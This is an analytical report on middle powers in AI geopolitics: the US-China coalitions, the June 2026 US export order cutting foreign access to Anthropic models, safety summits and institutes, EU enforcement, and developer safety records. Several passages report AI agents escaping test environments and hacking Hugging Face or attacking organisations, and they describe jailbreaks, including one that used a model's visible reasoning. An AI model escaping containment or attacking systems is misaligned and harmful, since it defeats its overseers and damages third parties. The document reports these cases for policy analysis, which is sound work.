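China has a practical reason to be welcoming. The United States already has a large network of allies, while China has to build a coalition, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told the Associated Press in *Everyone is hedging* (2026). China can offer cheap open models to almost anyone. The United States has more advanced chips, which it can offer or withhold.

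### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. The country has minerals that chip makers need and cheap electricity for data centres. Earlier in 2026 its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials.

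"We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press. She also called her country's position "very precarious".

In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. Brookings points out that the letter does not name China, so its wording could also cover an independent project by Europe, Japan and South Korea.

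By October the department was taking a similar line in public, saying that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for superintelligence. The word "substantively" could exempt a country that joins WAICO but does little there. Nvidia's best chips need an American licence to enter Kazakhstan, so Washington could put considerable pressure on the data-centre deal if it decided Kazakhstan was too involved in WAICO.

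### Whether hedging calms the race

A country in both groups could pass on warnings about dangerous models, or help the blocs agree on common terms for reporting accidents. Kazakhstan has done neither so far, and it has little experience of frontier AI. A useful intermediary would need technical knowledge and the trust of both sides. Singapore has more of both than Kazakhstan, and it brought American and Chinese safety researchers together before WAICO existed. American and Chinese leaders can also talk directly, as Trump and Xi did in Beijing in May 2026.

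Hedging also encourages each superpower to make better offers, which usually involve more AI infrastructure. Supporters of the Emirati chip deal argued that if the United States refused to sell, China would sell instead. Huawei makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia and has many customers at home, which weakened that argument. But a government that fears losing a country to its rival can still loosen its export rules, even when the rival has little to sell.

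The offers have had little effect on frontier AI so far. Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW is not yet running, Kazakhstan's data centres are mostly plans, and the leading developers already have strong reasons to hurry. The contest for members has probably done more to spread chips and models than to bring forward the next frontier model. Their spread makes misuse and theft harder to prevent, but it leaves more countries with some AI capacity of their own.

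The US demand for exclusivity might slow this bidding, since a country that has chosen a side can no longer play one superpower off against the other. Exclusivity would also leave fewer countries that both superpowers could accept as inspectors. The Emirates has already lost much of its claim to that role by cutting its AI ties with China, and its leading AI company may soon have to become American.

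## The 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's newest models, and for most of the next 18 days nobody could use them. Supporters of sovereign AI often argue that countries dependent on foreign models will eventually build their own. If they are right, American restrictions could add competitors to the AI race. The June episode offers some evidence on whether restrictions have that effect.

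### From wider access to none

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations used it to repair flaws in their own code before attackers could exploit them. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of those countries, which includes France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

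On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both versions off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

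The order did not affect Anthropic's other models. Foreign organisations already using the older Mythos Preview should therefore have been able to continue using it, although Winter-Levy describes the order as ending all foreign access to Mythos.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some "trusted partners", mainly large American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed.

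OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day but limited access to a small group whose names it had given the government. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that the group had 20 members. Winter-Levy says the government barred a public release, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a request. OpenAI may have seen little difference between a request and a ban after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

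The department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5. Washington later lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 too.

### The security reason and the legal basis

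The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. However, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the danger overstated in an open letter.

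Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in his letter to Anthropic, Gizmodo reported. It was an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Anthropic letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

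Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries, including allies. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release. The government would probably reply that a foreign developer could collect enough answers to train an imitation (distillation). Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A legal-technology company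 challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back the controls. Spencer Fane points out that the department set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Foreign governments got no assurances either.

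A future order could be easier for Washington to impose. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If AI developers introduce reliable checks, the government could cut off foreigners without also cutting off American businesses.

### What foreign cyber defenders lost

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published on 3 June, nine days before the order, warned that most governments and central banks lacked the data, tools and contacts to prepare for an AI-driven cyber crisis, and could come to depend on American companies for their security. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had offered the EU access, but most others had nothing comparable. This warning came from a think tank, not from a government that lost access in June. OpenAI similarly said that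 its own limited release kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them".

The suspension itself probably did little damage to cyber defence. Anthropic had said on 2 June that defenders' main difficulty was now checking and repairing the flaws they already knew about. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. A Dutch water company with a long list of repairs could keep working through it without Mythos 5. Many Glasswing partners also maintain software used in other countries, so their repairs protect foreign users too.

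A longer suspension would be more dangerous, especially if attackers had a model as good as the one defenders had lost. Foreign governments also learned from the June order that they could lose access to an American model within 90 minutes.

### Whether it led to rival projects

Several governments and companies announced AI decisions in the following months. Brookings discusses some of them as responses to dependence in general, but most were under way before the order.

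| Decision | What came before | Likely influence of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| The EU joins Pax Silica, late June | France had opposed joining | Unclear, and it moved the EU closer to Washington |
| Japan's Noetra begins full-scale development, July | Japanese newspapers reported the government's funding plan in December 2025 | Little |
| The EU opens its gigafactory tender, 30 July | The Commission announced the programme in February 2025 | Little |
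| South Korea picks three teams to continue in its model contest, August | The contest began in June 2025 | Little |
| Samsung leads a €3 billion investment in Mistral, about September | Mistral had raised €1.7 billion a year earlier | Possible |
| South Korea funds a separate frontier project, December | The ministry traces its change of plan to April 2026 | Plausible |

South Korea's frontier project is the best candidate for a rival that dependence on American models helped to create. But the Mythos preview prompted the project two months before the order. At most, the order made it easier to persuade the National Assembly to fund it.

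The order had a clearer effect on public debate. The Europe 2031 scenario, which calls for heavy investment in computing power, came out on 11 June, the day before the cut-off. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron says the scenario became one of the year's most discussed papers within days and suspects that the timing helped. Caudron argues instead that Europe should concentrate on using AI well and leave the race for the most powerful model to others.

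The arguments predated the order. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) made the case for sovereign AI in February, and Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access to frontier models would become scarce and selective.

No government, therefore, has clearly started a frontier project because of the June order. This is only weak evidence against the claim that dependence causes racing, because large projects take more than six months to plan and access returned quickly. A year-long cut-off might have produced a very different response. So far, the evidence fits the more modest claim that dependence helps existing national programmes get funding.

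A national model would only partly solve the problem, because the department that cut off Fable 5 also controls exports of Nvidia's chips. But a country can keep using the chips it already has after an embargo, whereas it loses access to a model hosted by an American company as soon as the company switches it off.

Downloading an open-weight model gives much the same protection for far less money. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, and advises governments to make sure they can switch suppliers. Open-weight models would be less useful to cyber defenders, who may need a model at least as good as the attackers' best. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that governments need to separate the uses that require frontier AI from those for which "good enough" will do.

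### Carnegie's four scenarios

In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, Winter-Levy treats the June restrictions as an early sign of one possible future. The analysis describes four scenarios, which combine fast or slow AI progress with a large or small gap between the best models and cheap alternatives.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Sensible response | Effect on the race |
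|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Give the United States a reason not to cut off access | Adds bargaining power |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate access to the best models | Adds bargaining power |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services around AI quickly | Spreads use |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use AI better than other countries do | Spreads use |

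Chokepoint World and its response are Winter-Levy's. The other three rows are inferred from the scenarios' names and the two variables.

In the Chokepoint World scenario, more compute keeps producing much better models. American companies learn to prevent distillation, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The best models have military and cyber abilities far beyond those of Mythos, so the US government restricts access to them. Winter-Levy advises using a position in the supply chain as protection against a cut-off. This advice is aimed mainly at Chokepoint World, though it would help in almost all the scenarios.

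None of the four responses requires a middle power to build a frontier model. In Chokepoint World, a country would most want its own model but have little hope of catching up. If the gap between the best models and the alternatives is small, a country can use a cheap alternative. Building a competitor makes the most sense under Tiered Access, where the best models are much better than the alternatives but improve slowly enough for a well-funded project to catch up.

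The June order also shows the limits of bargaining power. It barred Dutch and South Korean citizens along with all other foreigners, even though the Netherlands and South Korea hold two of the strongest positions in the chip supply chain. Neither government had publicly threatened to withhold anything if it lost access to a model, so American officials had little reason to expect retaliation. Such a position is more likely to protect a country's access if Washington knows in advance what it would lose by cutting that country off.

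Forethought suggests other ways to ensure access, such as hosting secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, using their models so widely that a cut-off becomes costly, and buying shares in the companies. None of these would add a competitor to the AI race, but new data centres and investment could help the leading developers move faster.

A large user base or local hosting might not protect access. The order went ahead even though Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Hosting the model in Paris would not have given French users a legal way to keep it, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) objects that tying European industry to American AI companies would only deepen its dependence. Chatham House accepts that siding with one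 superpower can be sensible for countries under military threat or with little technical capacity, but warns that they would have few options if that superpower's priorities changed.

### The case for restricting access

Restrictions can also reduce risk. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Limiting who can use it gives criminals fewer chances to misuse it and rival developers fewer chances to distil it. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes in chip controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic benefits commercially from rules against copying its models, but the concern is reasonable. Gan's race model also supports slowing the spread of ideas to followers.

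The June order was a poor way to get these benefits, because nationality is a weak guide to whether someone will misuse a model. It put the same restriction on a Belgian hospital's security team as on a hostile intelligence agency. The order did not cover American criminals, who would have lost access only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone. A determined foreign developer could also use an American customer's account. Glasswing's approach of checking each organisation before giving it access was better suited to the danger.

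Restricting one company's model may also delay the spread of its capabilities only briefly. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other developers to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was already competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of cyber abilities, while producing about a third as much text. The government restricted that model too, but it could not have restricted a Chinese open-weight model. Foreign users who lose American services have more reason to choose one.

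Pressure from the US government led to some safety improvements. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. The government could have asked for all of this without barring foreigners. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

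## The safety record of middle-power governments and developers

In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to make safety changes by restricting who could use its models. Middle powers have less leverage over American companies, so they have relied on summits, testing institutes and rules for their own markets. Through these efforts, governments and companies have made many promises and done a fair amount of work, but there are far fewer known cases of a leading lab changing what it did as a result.

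### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later hosts moved the agenda from catastrophic risk towards growth and access to AI, and the declarations gained signatories as they became less specific about danger.

| Summit | Main results | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognise that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group plans government testing of new models | China signed the declaration but did not join the testing plan |
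| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promise safety frameworks. 27 countries and the EU agree to work on shared risk thresholds | China did not sign the governments' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories back "inclusive and sustainable" AI | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorse voluntary cooperation, mainly on spreading AI's benefits | Neither superpower, but the text has no binding limits |

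Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement because it found the text too vague on global governance and national security. At the same summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

The Seoul commitments were the most demanding. Each company promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a framework defining the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

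By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR, a Californian group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit didn't prompt them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the weeks before or during the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. This is probably the clearest effect any of the summits has had on American developers, though it was limited to what the companies published, and they can rewrite the frameworks at any time.

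In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) find that most governance efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. They think better-designed summits can't fix this, because the United States sees no reason to bind its industry and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential model weights. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety. In their view, the most useful thing governments can do beforehand is to have draft treaties and technical experts ready.

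Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a session at the New Delhi summit in which ministers from Singapore and Malaysia discussed what smaller states could do. Singapore's Josephine Teo accepted that small states cannot dictate rules for AI built elsewhere, but thought they could turn scientific findings into workable standards. She compared this to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft only after extensive testing and simulation. Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo warned that standards have no impact without an agency to enforce them. Singapore planned to update its list of research priorities, and Malaysia wanted permanent institutions for a South-East Asian safety network. Switzerland will host the next summit.

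### What the safety institutes have changed

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France followed Britain in setting up testing bodies. In November 2024 these six countries, along with Australia, Kenya, the EU and the United States, held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

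The network mostly works on testing methods. In one joint exercise, several members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Korean, Farsi and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. American companies have less reason to check other languages carefully, so it makes sense for middle powers to do so. But the exercise was designed to improve testing, and neither developer had to change anything.

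Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest record of any of these bodies. In late 2024 it published pre-release tests, run with its American counterpart, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it examined. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

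Some of the institute's findings have changed products. In 2025 OpenAI gave it access to the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said these reports led it to fix configuration faults and retrain the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards because government testers found a universal jailbreak. These are the best-documented cases of a middle-power government improving the safety of a frontier model.

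Both accounts come from the companies, which also employ other testers who might have found the same faults. The American institute took part in the same programme, so Britain can't claim all the credit for Anthropic's change. The British institute has no power to order a delay, and there appears to be no public case in which its findings stopped a release.

The institute has also influenced its own government. On 29 November 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI that helps build its successors. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they knew of no method for making a model consistently act as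 its developers intend. They also noted that OpenAI had valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Burnham called for an international agreement the next day. Few governments have advisers who have tested enough frontier models to write such a letter.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Mistral Large 4 is probably covered, since its training would have passed that threshold even if its training cluster ran at only 40% of full speed.

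These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, fine developers and order them to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also request source code and appoint outside experts to evaluate a model (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn.

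The new powers arrived just after a serious test case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission's response has escalated slowly:

- **August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on the 24th, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).
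- **September:** A Commission spokesman told the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).
- **October:** News emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).
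- **November:** The Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).
- **December:** Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

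The Commission has used its power to question companies, but there is no public record of it imposing a fine or compelling an evaluation. The companies' answers about changes to their practices might show that the law made a difference, but the Commission hasn't published them.

Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which may be an early sign that the law is having an effect. But according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. A notification that arrives after the public announcement gives regulators little time to warn anyone, though it does at least give them a formal case to pursue.

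A more basic weakness is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Lawyers who discussed the case in October doubted that the Act applied. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg argued that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the EU has little authority over models that companies use only internally, which may include some of the most dangerous.

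The Commission also has few people to enforce the AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit in July. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a company used.

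### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Japan passed a lighter law in May 2025. Both laws require much less of frontier developers than the EU does.

| | European Union | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers extra duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $22,000) | None |
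| Earliest fines | August 2026 | January 2027 | Not applicable |

South Korea's strictest AI rules apply only to systems that pass a compute threshold, use the most advanced technology and pose a grave risk to people's basic rights. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks and monitor the systems continuously, according to Financial News. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that they may need a risk-management plan covering a system's whole life. When the law took effect, officials believed no existing model met all the conditions, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

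South Korea's planned frontier project may soon reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If each of its 10,000 processors does the work of ten H100s and training runs at 40% of full speed, the project would reach the threshold in about a month. The science ministry would then be applying the rules to a company partly owned by the state, which is the conflict that troubled the officials in RAND Europe's exercises.

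South Korea's government has promised a grace period of at least a year. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the ministry will not investigate or punish companies during this period, and may extend it. AlgeriaTech, however, says only the fines are on hold, and officials can still inspect companies and order them to suspend a service. Either way, I don't expect the fines to change a frontier lab's decisions. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual sales up to $300 million, more than 13,000 times South Korea's maximum for a single violation.

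The law can still affect how companies enter the market. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, US government advice for exporters, recommends that American companies check whether they comply before launching a product there. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud division has praised South Korea's emphasis on guidance in the first year as an example for other countries. Amazon would be subject to the law, so its approval is not strong evidence that the law is working. No leading lab is known to have changed a model's safeguards because of it.

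Japan's AI law contains no fines. Under it, the government's main task is to promote AI, companies are asked to cooperate, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. Japan has had more influence abroad through the Hiroshima process, which it started in 2023 as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since filed reports under it with the OECD. These reports make it easier to compare companies, but developers choose what to disclose and face no penalty for poor answers. In New Delhi, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most important infrastructure to build next.

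### Can the EU enforce its rules against American pressure?

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the EU will struggle to enforce any requirement that becomes a real burden, because a frontier developer that finds it too annoying can ask the US government for help and use its own economic weight. Leicht rates the code of practice highly as a way to apply the law, but doubts that it adds much to California's transparency law, SB 53. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that fear of an American backlash has helped push the EU towards "competitiveness" and away from safety, which supports Leicht's argument about enforcement.

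The EU's record on other technology laws suggests that American pressure makes enforcement harder without preventing it. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its rules for large digital platforms, despite American objections. That December it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under another law. Later that month, the US government barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country. American threats may well have had some effect, since the X fine was small for a company of its size and the Commission took two years to reach it.

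The timing of the AI Act supports the same conclusion. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. But it let its powers over the most capable models take effect on schedule, even though almost all of those models come from American companies, and it sent its first requests within about three weeks.

The US government has also become less hostile to some of the EU's aims. In June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The order rejects compulsory licensing. California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report serious safety incidents. An American company already preparing these reports at home would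 find it harder to argue that sending one to Brussels was intolerable.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for global AI rules, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said this would take time. Leicht expects even a Democratic administration to resist European regulation of American AI companies.

Recalling a model would be the hardest power to use, because the EU would cut off its own companies and citizens, much as Washington did in June, and many of them would blame the Commission. Fines and demands for information do far less damage to Europeans. Leicht's argument seems right about the most drastic measures but too pessimistic about the rest. A formal investigation that ended with an unpopular order to OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test than anything the Commission has done so far.

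### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposal of 30 November is the newest of these efforts and so far the least developed. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

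No country has signed anything, and the proposal specifies no compute threshold, inspectorate or penalty. Britain turned down the Paris statement partly because the text was vague, and will need to be much more exact this time. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. The latest budget included £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't specify how much will go to testing.

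Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a dispute with Washington over a British law but leaves the institute relying on companies' goodwill in the meantime. A law giving the institute a right to test models would also have shown other governments what Britain meant by independent checks.

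The G20 is a good forum for this because it includes both superpowers and most of the larger middle powers. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the United States and China to take part. Incident reporting looks like the most realistic part, since companies can report incidents without revealing their model weights. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on if Wilkinson and colleagues are right about Chinese objections to inspection.

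### Which developers kept the Seoul promise

Six companies from middle powers made the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, half had published a framework by December 2025:

| Developer | Country | Made the Seoul commitments | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | No |
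| Samsung | South Korea | Yes | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Yes | No |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | No | No |

LG AI Research signed a broader pledge at the Seoul summit that did not require a safety framework. Of the companies that made the Seoul commitments, which did require one, nine of the 11 American companies had published a framework and none of the three Chinese companies had. Middle-power developers met this requirement less often than American ones and more often than Chinese ones, though the groups are very small. Outside the Seoul process, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a detailed framework for frontier risks.

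Mistral's case is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. By signing the EU's code of practice, the company agreed to write a safety framework and show it to the AI Office, so regulators may know much more about its plans than its users do. Samsung's record is easier to excuse than most, since it mainly makes chips and devices and has not released a model close to the frontier.

G42's framework focuses on biological and cyber threats and requires stricter safeguards as a model's abilities cross set thresholds. Naver promised to reassess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Neither company has had a model powerful enough to test whether it would hold back a release, so their promises of restraint have been easy to make.

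Independent assessments have not rated any company's risk management highly. In October 2024, the French nonprofit SaferAI ranked Anthropic first with 2.2 out of 5, which it called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Mistral, Meta and xAI "very weak". Researchers later assessed the 12 safety frameworks published after the Seoul summit, including those from G42, Naver and Cohere, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%.

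The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known safety grades for AI developers. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received between C and C+, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers were all in the D range. The index did not grade any middle-power developers, which is reasonable for an index of the leading companies but means that developers such as Mistral and LG face less public scrutiny.

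### How their models did in safety tests

Published tests of middle-power models are scarce, and most concern Mistral. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI tried to get harmful answers from two of Mistral's image-reading models and succeeded with 68% of its prompts. It judged the models 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

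In November 2025 Cisco tested eight open-weight models against attacks carried out over several rounds of conversation. Mistral Large 2 had the worst result, with attacks succeeding 93% of the time, compared with 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 26% for a small Google model. Enkrypt AI and Cisco both sell products that protect AI systems, so they benefit when models look unsafe. Mistral Large 2 was also more than a year old when Cisco tested it, and newer models may do better.

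Chinese models have done badly too. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek and Mistral results aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different prompts and methods, but they suggest that both developers' models had much weaker safeguards than the best American models at the time.

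A researcher at the security company Adversa AI got past the safeguards of the Emirati model K2 Think within hours of its release in September 2025. The developers had made the model's full reasoning visible for the sake of openness, including the rules it was trying to follow. The researcher used this to work around the rules one by one.

LG reported that K-EXAONE scored higher than Chinese open models on a Korean safety test. LG designed the test itself, so the result needs independent confirmation. The test may still cover things that American tests miss, such as topics that are sensitive mainly in South Korea. South Korea's AI safety institute could cheaply add a safety score to the national contest by running the same test on all three remaining models and publishing the results.

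### What their open models add to the danger

Weak safeguards matter less in an open-weight model than they appear to, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, often at little cost. A criminal with some technical skill would care more about what the model can do than about how often it refuses. Safeguards still stop casual misuse, and they matter more when people use the model through a company's service.

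By that standard, Mistral Large 4 probably adds little to the risk of serious misuse. Chinese developers had already released open-weight models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis index, and an attacker could download one of those instead. The Falcon and K2 models add even less. A government that blocked Mistral's releases would do very little to reduce misuse unless it could also persuade Chinese companies to stop releasing theirs.

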